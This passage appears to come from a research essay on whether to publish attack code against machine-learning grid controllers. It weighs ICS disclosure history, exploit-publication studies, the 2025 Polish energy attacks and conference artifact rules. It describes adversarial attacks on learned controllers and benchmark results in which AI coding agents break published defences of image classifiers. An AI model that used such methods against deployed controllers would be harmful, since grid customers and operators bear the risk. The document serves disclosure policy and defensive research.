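Ten years later, the security company Forescout looked at how much had changed. SecurityWeek's *From Basecamp to Icefall* reports that Forescout found 56 flaws in products from ten vendors, all caused by designs that lacked basic security. Forescout's head of security research said that "not much" had improved since Basecamp. About 70% of the devices his team analysed had some kind of security certification. Forescout's *OT:ICEFALL* gives a later total of 61 flaws and 13 vendors. Forescout told the vendors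 about the flaws, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2022) issued advisories with basic protective measures.

Forescout's study isn't a clean test of Basecamp's effect, because its researchers were looking for this kind of flaw and were likely to find some, and nobody knows how many there would have been without Basecamp. But the rapid change Peterson had hoped for across the industry clearly did not happen. Embarrassing a vendor may improve its next model, but it does little for controllers that are already installed. Many of the products had been designed long before and were still in production, and their users couldn't simply replace them all.

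### How many public tools there are, and how often attackers use them

The usual evidence for ICS-CERT's prediction about attackers is a count of the tools and exploits they can download. In 2020 the security company FireEye was tracking nearly 100 tools for industrial systems, according to SecurityWeek. Of these, 28% find industrial devices on a network and 24% exploit software. FireEye also tracked hundreds of exploit modules for programs such as Metasploit. Help Net Security's *Widely available ICS attack tools lower the barrier for attackers* (2020) reports that these modules covered more than 500 vulnerabilities, 71% of which FireEye classed as potential zero-days, meaning flaws with no fix yet available. Two years later, Mandiant's *Uncover Operational Technology Threats with Data Collection* put the figures at more than 530 vulnerabilities and 73%.

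FireEye argued that these tools let attackers skip some of the specialised learning that industrial systems require. That is plausible, but a count of tools does not measure how many people use them.

*Examining ICS/OT Exploits* (Baines, 2021) comes closer to measuring how often attackers use public exploits. Baines, who worked at the industrial security company Dragos, studied vulnerabilities published between 2010 and April 2021. Dragos tracked more than 3,000 that affect industrial networks. More than 400 of them had a public exploit, and attackers were known to have used 54 of those. Baines gives the share as just under 10%, but 54 out of slightly more than 400 is about 13%. He may have divided by the total number of public exploits, nearly 600, which would give about 9%.

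Baines calls his figure a minimum because few companies can see what happens on the lower levels of an industrial network, where the controllers are. However, almost 30% of the exploits may be useless in an industrial setting because they need conditions such as a user clicking on a link. FireEye had earlier counted only five known cases of exploitation among nearly 1,600 industrial flaws, according to SecurityWeek. The counts probably differ partly because Baines includes office software and remote-access products that are also found on industrial networks.

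These counts don't show that publication caused the attacks. Showing that would require comparing flaws that have a public exploit with similar flaws that don't. Baines also notes that security vendors use published exploits to improve detection, and that experts disagree about whether fewer exploits would be better overall.

### What studies of ordinary software found

Studies of ordinary software do make comparisons of this kind. *The Effects of Information Disclosure Policy on the Diffusion of Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2012) compared flaws that researchers disclosed in full with flaws that went through limited disclosure. Three volumes of *Prioritization to Prediction*, a series of reports by the research firm Cyentia Institute and the security company Kenna, also bear on the question. These are volume 1, volume 6 (summarised in Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?*)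 and volume 7.

| Study | Data | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mitra and Ransbotham | Attacks on flaws with full or limited disclosure | Full disclosure sped up the spread of attacks and raised the risk of a first attack |
| Cyentia Institute, volume 1 | 94,597 vulnerabilities | Detected exploitation rose fivefold once exploit code was public |
| Cyentia Institute, volume 6 | 473 vulnerabilities from 2019 that attackers had used | Attackers gained a 47-day head start when exploit code came out before a patch |
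| Cyentia Institute, volume 7 | Scan and repair data from nearly 500 organisations, among other sources | Exploitation moved 98 days earlier when exploit code came out before a patch |

All four results suggest that publication helps attackers, but the fivefold rise in volume 1 could reflect better detection rather than more attacks. Security products recognise many attacks by comparing them with known exploits. When an exploit becomes public, vendors can write a rule for it, and attacks that previously went unnoticed start to appear in the data. Suppose attackers use a flaw 100 times a month throughout, and detectors catch 10% of attacks before the exploit is public and 50% afterwards. Detections then rise fivefold, from 10 to 50, although the number of attacks hasn't changed. Cyentia Institute made earlier detection one of the three hypotheses in volume 7.

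Volume 6 is limited in a different way, because all 473 vulnerabilities in the study had already been exploited. It can show when attacks began, but not whether publication made an attack more likely. Most of the attacks also stayed small, since only 6% of the exploits released before a patch were detected by more than one organisation in a hundred.

The evidence that publication speeds up repair is weaker. Duo's *Public Exploits Give Attackers a Head Start* notes that defenders also got some benefit from exploit code released before a patch. But volume 7 tested the question directly and concluded that releasing exploits before patches harms defenders. This finding doesn't cover code released after owners have a patch to install.

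### Carrying the results over to slow-moving equipment

The software studies assume that a patch will arrive and that most owners will install it fairly soon. A hypothetical example shows how the effect of publishing exploit code changes when a controller goes unpatched. A flaw becomes public on day 0, and attackers would normally start using it on day 150. Published exploit code brings this forward by 98 days, to day 52. A company that patches its computers on day 100 is exposed for 48 days instead of none. A plant that runs its controller unpatched for ten years is exposed for 3,598 days instead of 3,500, an increase of less than 3%.

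This makes publication look almost harmless for old equipment, but only if attackers would have worked out the exploit anyway. If a lack of specialised knowledge would have stopped them for the full ten years, publication accounts for all 3,598 days. Forescout's researchers needed between one day and two weeks to understand and exploit the simplest industrial protocols, and about six months of one person's work for complicated product families. A well-funded group could manage that but a bored amateur probably couldn't, so publication matters most for attackers of modest skill.

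Publication also helps less when equipment is hard to replace, as in the case of Basecamp, because an exploit can't speed up a repair that nobody offers.

Learned grid controllers are closer to ordinary software in this respect. A developer can retrain one and deliver it as an update, although the operator will want to test the new version thoroughly. The grid itself is much slower to change. If a trained adversary finds a line whose loss no controller can handle, the permanent fix may be to build a new line, which can take years.

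### What recent grid attackers did

Attackers with enough money don't have to wait for researchers to publish attacks. CISA's *APT Cyber Tools Targeting ICS/SCADA Devices* describes tools that state-backed groups had for attacking industrial controllers. The tools automate so much of the work that less skilled operators can carry out attacks that would otherwise take an expert.

The best-documented recent attack on a power system used simpler means. On 29 December 2025, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, describes the aim as purely destructive. It adds that even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid. The farms lost contact with the distribution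 operators but kept generating. At the heat and power plant, security software stopped the attackers' file-destroying program while it was running.

The attackers relied heavily on default passwords, accounts without multi-factor authentication, and general-purpose tools that anyone can download. They needed no advanced research, and withholding academic attack code would not have hindered them. But their use of free tools is evidence in favor of withholding, since it shows that attackers do use what others have published when it suits them.

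AI played only a small part, and the attackers did not target a learned model. CERT Polska judges that a language model probably wrote one function in the program used against the manufacturing company. The function's method of overwriting files was slower than overwriting them completely, though it was apparently meant to save time.

A second, smaller heat and power plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, was attacked the same month, as CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed in August 2026. The attackers shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats its water, but the staff responded quickly and the heat supply continued. The attackers got in by a route that, as far as CERT Polska knows, nobody had seen in a real attack before, so they could do more than try default passwords.

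The attackers also searched for files and emails about industrial control systems. CERT Polska doesn't report that they stole a grid model, but an intruder who wanted one to prepare consistent false readings would look in the same places.

### Why no known attack has targeted a learned grid controller

No one is publicly known to have attacked a power grid through a learned model. This would be expected even if such attacks were practical, because there are so few targets. If five grid operators used learned controllers, and each had a 2% chance per year of suffering such an attack, the chance of a year with no attacks would be about 90% (0.98⁵). With 500 operators at the same level of risk, it would be less than one in 20,000. Today's situation is much closer to five operators than to 500, so the absence of known cases offers little reassurance.

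While easier methods such as default passwords still work, attackers also have little reason to study how a neural network responds to altered readings. That could change as operators improve their basic security and give learned controllers more authority.

Some attacks may also go unrecognised or unreported. The public did not learn about the second Polish plant for more than seven months, even though a turbine there had visibly stopped. Experts can also disagree about who was responsible for even a well-studied incident. CERT Polska linked the December attacks to a group associated with Russia's security service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos blamed a different group with moderate confidence, as The Hacker News (2026) reports.

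An attack on a learned controller would leave fewer traces than one that stops a turbine. A bad switching recommendation could come from altered readings, a faulty meter or poor training, and all three look the same to the operator. To identify the cause, investigators would need a record of the readings the controller received and independent measurements from the same moment. At the Polish wind and solar farms, the attackers reset the network devices they had entered through, and CERT Polska could not recover complete logs from any of them.

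## Should attack code for grid controllers be published?

Researchers who break a machine-learning grid controller in simulation normally describe the attack in a paper, sometimes with pseudo-code. They must also decide whether to publish the attack code and any trained adversary. Experience with industrial control systems doesn't settle the question, and much depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the code.

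### When publication helps defenders more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the conditions under which publishing research reduces misuse. It followed a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from software security, where researchers routinely publish flaws. Two master's students rebuilt the model and published their version to show that withholding it was futile.

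Attackers gain from a publication if they can use the knowledge in it and would not have found it anyway. The largest gains therefore go to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Defenders gain only if the knowledge is new to them, an effective fix exists, and the fix reaches everyone who needs it without too much expense or disruption.

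Software flaws usually meet these conditions, since a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Mechanical locks don't meet them. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Learned grid controllers fall in between, because a developer can retrain the neural network but can't replace a critical power line.

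Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing a significant share of AI research would harm security on balance. Their main reason is that AI can exploit social habits that are very hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. This reason does not apply to grid controllers, because an attack on one exploits a program, its measurements and the network around it. Engineers can change all three, though at very different speeds.

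Some of their advice does apply to grid controllers. They reject the excuse that another team will soon publish the same thing, and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Their analysis leaves out the general benefits of open science, so a release that slightly harms security could still be worthwhile overall.

### The case for release

The argument for publishing attack code has four premises:

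1. Other researchers need to check claims about attacks.
2. Researchers can compare defences only by testing them against the same attacks.
3. Developers can use attacks to train better controllers.
4. Keeping the code secret protects very little.

Independent checking is rare at present, since only four of the 34 papers that Sánchez and colleagues audited supplied attack code. But an attack can sometimes be checked without the program that found it. For example, a list of the disconnected power lines is enough to replay a line-disconnection attack. A claim that a defence works is much harder to check, because it covers attacks that nobody has tried yet. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences for image classifiers that later analysis showed to be ineffective. For checking a defence, its own code is more useful than someone else's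 attack.

This objection holds for single failures, but most papers also report how often an attack succeeds, how much worse it is than random noise and how little the attacker has to know. A recording of altered readings can't show that an attacker with only 360 queries would have found them, so another team has to run the search to check that.

The need for common attacks is easier to justify. Chen, Arnold and colleagues hoped the tasks they released with *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* would provide standard comparisons. Suppose one team's controller loses 20% of its reward under attack and another team's loses 35%, but each team wrote its own attack. The second controller may still be better, because it may have faced a stronger attack. Even two versions of the same published attack algorithm can give different scores if one takes smaller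 steps or stops sooner.

The objection to publishing is that developers may overfit to a shared attack, as happened with the defended Go program. This is less of a problem for attack code than for recordings or a single trained adversary, because the code builds a new attack for each controller. Even so, a controller can resist one method and still be weak against another. A shared attack is best treated as a minimum standard, because failing it reveals a weakness but passing it is little evidence of security.

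The training argument is weaker. Training against an adversary did help the KAIST controller, but a developer who can train a controller can usually train an adversary too, since they already have the simulator, the controller and the computing power. Released code saves effort, especially for a team without a security specialist, and adversaries from several teams will probably expose more weaknesses than one team's own. But developers can get most of this benefit without a public release.

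Sánchez and colleagues write that "it is not good practice to expect security by code secrecy". Withholding the code would delay an expert only slightly, especially as random disconnection already causes much of the damage. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging only by the most capable attackers. Code helps less capable people most, because experts can write their own from the paper.

Writing attack code and breaking into a control room's network are separate skills, though the usual defense of publishing is that people who can't do the first can't do the second either. A group like the one that attacked Poland's wind and solar farms may be good at breaking into industrial networks without having anyone who understands reinforcement learning. Ready-made code would supply the missing skill, so publishing it would probably help some attackers, though not many.

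### The case against release

Opponents of release can argue that an attack could do severe harm, and that the harm would fall on people who had no say in the decision to publish. They can add that utilities update slowly, that retraining a controller takes longer than a quick patch, and that nobody can take back published code.

There is little evidence of severe harm so far, because the learned controllers nearest to live use only advise operators, and protection equipment may contain a failure. But even a small probability can matter when many people depend on the grid. If a release raises the yearly chance of a day-long blackout for a million people by one in 100,000, the expected harm is 10 person-days without power a year, and the benefit of better-tested controllers could easily be greater. If the increase is one in 1,000, the expected harm is 1,000 person-days a year. Nobody knows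 the true increase well enough to choose between these estimates.

Weighing expected harm also doesn't address the objection that customers bear the risk without consenting to it, while researchers get the credit. But withholding the code doesn't respect customers' wishes any better, because they also have no say when an operator installs a controller that no outsider has tested. It would be more sensible for researchers to consult someone who can speak for customers, such as the operator or a regulator. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) helps research teams work out whom their work could affect.

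Learned controllers are easier to update than other industrial equipment, for which slow updates are a serious problem. Sánchez and colleagues note that most learned models run in a utility's data centre, not on the devices in substations. The operator can therefore replace a central controller once for the whole grid. If the controller only makes recommendations, the operator can also switch it off and return to the previous method the same day. Switching it off becomes harder as the operator comes to depend on it. For example, an operator that runs its lines closer to their limits because the controller relieves overloads would have to pay for redispatch without it. Slow updating is therefore a fairly weak reason to keep attack code secret today, but it could become a strong one.

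The worry about retraining is better supported. A software patch often changes only a few lines of a program, but retraining changes the parameters of the whole neural network. The controller may then respond differently in situations unrelated to the attack, so the operator has to test all of it again. Retraining may also fail, or make the controller worse at ordinary operation, as training with an opponent did in van der Sar and colleagues' tests.

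Developers can fix some weaknesses more quickly by changing the rules around the neural network instead of retraining it. They could lower the line loading at which the controller starts to act, or reject a reading that is inconsistent with neighbouring ones. Either change would stop some observation attacks within days, but neither helps much if an adversary has found a line whose loss the controller can't handle. Researchers should therefore find out which kind of repair their attack calls for before they set a publication date.

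Researchers can publish withheld attack code later, but once it is published they can't withdraw the copies other people have downloaded, so waiting is safer when the risk is unclear. They may lose the code while they wait, but a university archive could prevent this by storing it and releasing it on a fixed date.

Released code also becomes harder to use as it ages. Carlini and colleagues found 211 papers on image-classifier defences with public code, but could reproduce only 46 after a few hours of work on each. This limits casual misuse, but a patient programmer can repair an old package, and the algorithm remains usable.

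### What code adds for an attacker and for a defender

| What an attack needs | Does released code provide it? | Does a developer testing a controller have it? |
|---|---|---|
| A way to alter readings or remove lines | No | Yes, in the simulator |
| An operator who acts on a learned controller's advice | No | Not needed |
| A model of that operator's grid | No, if the package uses a synthetic grid | Yes |
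| The controller, or a way to query it | Only if the operator uses a public controller | Yes |
| False readings that pass the operator's checks | Only if the researchers built this in | Yes, by testing against the real detector |
| A working search for damaging readings or lines | Yes | Often not |

Released code is immediately useful to a developer, who often lacks only the working search. An attacker has to obtain everything else as well, and the search is probably the easiest part to obtain.

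Releasing attack code makes the biggest difference to a few groups that are already dangerous, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attacker needs four things besides the code, has a one in ten chance of getting each, and has an even chance of writing the code without help. If these chances are independent, the attacker succeeds once in 20,000 tries. Released code doubles the rate to once in 10,000, which is still very low. For a group that already has the other four things, it raises the chance of success from 50% to 100%. Many such groups could write the code themselves, but perhaps not all.

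Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the idea in a publication is most valuable to highly capable groups, the code to less capable ones, and a trained model to people who can't afford the computing power to train one.

For line-disconnection attacks, the trained adversary may be safer to release than the code that produced it. An ordinary neural network trained on a 36-substation grid has a fixed set of inputs, and its outputs cover only that grid's lines, so it can't be used to select targets on a real network with different lines. The training code, however, could produce a new adversary for any grid that someone has a model of. Another team needs the trained adversary to confirm the published result, so researchers who are uneasy about releasing everything could publish the adversary and hold back the training code.

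### AI agents that rebuild attacks

AI coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, are reducing the difference between publishing a paper and publishing its code. The benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether they can attack defended image classifiers. An agent receives the code of a published defence and 1,000 images, and has to alter the images slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. The benchmark includes 51 defences from real research code and 24 simplified ones from a teaching exercise. The agent succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half its original level.

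In the first version of their paper (March 2025), Carlini and colleagues had agents work in four stages. The table shows the number of real defences, out of 51, for which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, completed each stage.

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier | 31 |
| Compute a gradient through it | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Extend it to a full attack of many steps | 11 |

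It broke 11 defences, or about 21%. Half of its 40 failures came at the first stage, before it had begun to attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow. The attempts were cheap, costing between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence depending on the model.

The newest published scores are from the July 2025 conference version, in which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and an ensemble of agents broke 37%. On the simplified defences, they broke 79% and 87% respectively. The benchmark's public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, include no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and no score for a 2026 model seems to be public. Today's agents would probably do better, so 37% is best read as a minimum.

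Good results on clean code don't predict good results on messy code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the simplified defences, nearly matching Opus 4, but only 13% of the real ones. An agent that can attack a tidy package for a 14-bus grid might fail against a utility's own software. Grid controllers may be easier targets than image classifiers in one respect, because the black-box attack from 2021 needs only the controller's outputs. An agent could therefore skip the gradient stage, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on nine defences.

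In the benchmark, agents worked mainly from the target's code. Giving them the paper that described the defence did not help and sometimes made them perform worse. Even a paper reporting a successful attack on the defence made no significant difference, so the benchmark doesn't show that agents can rebuild an attack from a paper. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a workshop paper from 2025, likewise reports that coding assistants built effective attacks on language-model defences after reading the defences' published code. Researchers who withhold attack code but publish the controller may therefore still be giving agents the material they find most useful.

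Public attack code helps agents too. According to *Claudini* (2026), agents that started from a library of existing attacks on language models produced attacks stronger than those of all 30-plus earlier methods. A developer testing a controller and someone planning an attack would both have this ability.

AI agents weaken both the case for withholding attack code and the case for releasing it. Intruders who lack machine-learning skill could get it from an agent, so withholding code protects less than it did. A developer with full access to the controller could have an agent build an adaptive attack, so releasing code helps less too. Attackers would still need access, a target and a grid model, and a rebuilt attack would not fully replace the original program for checking a published number.

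If AI agents become able to write attack code from a paper's description alone, withholding only the code will offer almost no protection. In a dangerous case, researchers would also have to consider withholding details from the paper.

### What security conferences require

The leading security conferences increasingly treat public code as the default. USENIX, a computing association that runs one of them, introduced a policy in its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* for 2025 requiring authors to make their results public or explain why they can't. For 2026, it required authors to make their artifacts, including code and data, available during review or explain in an appendix why they hadn't. Under such a rule, a promise to release code later, like the one Pan and colleagues made, would not be enough on its own.

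USENIX accepts ethical concerns as a reason for withholding material, such as zero-day exploits, but authors must still share whatever they safely can. It rejects papers that withhold artifacts without a satisfactory reason, even if it has already accepted them conditionally. secartifacts' *Ethics and open science policy* requires authors to share their artifacts "publicly and permanently", so offering code on request would not normally satisfy the rule.

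The conferences have also tightened their ethics rules. Since 2026, USENIX Security has required every submission to include an analysis of the people and organisations it could affect, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules*. Li (2026), in the university lecture *Ethics in Security and Privacy 2*, quotes the policy as including "society at large" and covering the present and future effects of publication.

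Another leading conference, ACM CCS, follows the same ethics policy in its 2026 paper template. It adds that approval from an institution's ethics board is neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient. For 2027, USENIX will ask reviewers to evaluate the ethics of both the research and the paper's implications, and may reject papers on ethical grounds.

A paper on grid attacks could therefore be rejected for sharing too little or for creating too much risk. An attack on a synthetic grid would be unlikely to qualify for the zero-day exception, because no real system has the flaw. An unreported attack on a controller in service is much closer to a zero-day.

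These rules don't apply to most grid research, though. Many of the papers that Sánchez and colleagues audited appeared at energy conferences or in journals such as *IEEE Transactions on Smart Grid*, which set their own policies. To get more usable code, an energy journal could adopt USENIX's approach, in which authors share code publicly unless they justify an exception.

### Forms of release

| Form of release | Reproducibility | Help to an attacker |
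|---|---|---|
| Open testbed with scores only | Others can repeat ordinary runs but have to trust the attack scores | Very little beyond the paper |
| Attacks on synthetic grids | Others can rerun the attack, change it and use it on new controllers | Small, since it gives a working method but no real target |
| Code on request | Full for approved users, as long as someone answers | Less than a public release, until someone leaks a copy |
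| Hosted test server | Others can test new controllers but can't inspect the attack | Very little, if the server limits queries |
| Notice to the vendor first | None until the agreed date, then whatever the researchers publish | Less than immediate publication, if a fix is ready by then |
| Nothing | None | None, but the weakness may remain |

Publishing attacks on synthetic grids offers the best reproducibility for a small increase in risk. When researchers can't yet judge the risk, it is reasonable to publish the testbed with only the scores. Others can then confirm that the controller was competent before the attack, but they can't tell a strong attack from a reporting error.

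Sharing attack code only on request is a possible compromise, but it depends on the authors staying reachable. They also can't check what a requester intends, only whether the request comes from a university address.

A hosted server would accept a controller, attack it in private and return the scores. The L2RPN competitions worked in a similar way, so the idea is practical. Because the attacks stay hidden, developers can't train against them directly. They can still submit many slightly different versions and report the one that scored best by chance, so the server should limit submissions. Operators are unlikely to upload controllers that contain confidential data, and somebody has to pay for the server after the research project ends.

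Giving notice to the vendor first is a form of coordinated disclosure. The researchers tell the people who can fix the problem, agree on a date with them and publish afterwards. For a grid controller, they often have to tell two organisations, because the developer can retrain the controller but only the operator can add meters or run the grid with more spare capacity.

One of the students who rebuilt GPT-2 said that people commonly wait about a month before publishing software flaws. A month is probably too short to retrain a controller and test it thoroughly. An open-ended delay would remove the pressure to fix it. A deadline of several months, extended only while repairs are under way, seems more suitable.

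Researchers can combine these forms. They can also put extra work into defensive tools, as Shevlane and Dafoe suggest, to make a release favour defence. For a grid controller, the release could include a detector for the altered readings, a retrained controller, and instructions for testing other controllers.

### Three cases

A gradient attack on a 14-bus toy grid is the easiest case to decide. The grid is a public standard, and the 2021 paper already gives the formulas and pseudo-code for this kind of attack. Researchers should publish everything, including the step sizes, query counts and seeds that other teams need to reproduce the results. Releasing only scores, or sharing code on request, would make the results harder to check without protecting anyone. There is usually no vendor to notify. The only precaution needed is to check that the package doesn't accidentally include an operator's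 data, for example in the demand series.

A trained adversary for a published agent, such as the one that Pan and colleagues trained against KAIST, has learned which lines matter on one synthetic grid, and the transfer results give no evidence that it would work on another. The training code is more reusable, but an attacker with a real grid model wouldn't need it to find critical lines. Publishing both the adversary and its training code therefore seems justified. The researchers could also train a few more adversaries and keep them on a hosted server, so that developers can't prepare for every attack.

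Researchers who plan to publish attack code should first check whether any operator uses the targeted agent or a controller derived from it. If one does, they should tell that operator about the weakness before releasing the code.

When an attack targets a controller in service and has been tested with real grid data, the researchers should not publish the code, the trained adversary or the recordings, or share them on request. Even a list of the removed lines is sensitive in this case. An outside test server is also unsuitable, because the operator would have to give up control of its data.

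The researchers should instead notify the operator and the developer. If several operators use the same product, a national agency such as CISA can coordinate the response. The operator can switch the controller off, or stop it from acting without approval, while the developer works on a repair. Once the repair is in place, the researchers can repeat the attack on a synthetic grid, publish that version in full, and report only a total from the real grid. This would also fit USENIX's rule that authors share whatever they safely can. A second team could check the confidential result under a non-disclosure agreement.

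This case is hardest when the operator ignores the notice. When the deadline passes, the researchers can go to the regulator and warn publicly that this type of controller has failed, without releasing the grid data or identifying the critical lines. Publishing those details might force the operator to act, but it would expose customers to the risk in the meantime. If the only remedy is a new power line, the details may have to stay confidential for years.
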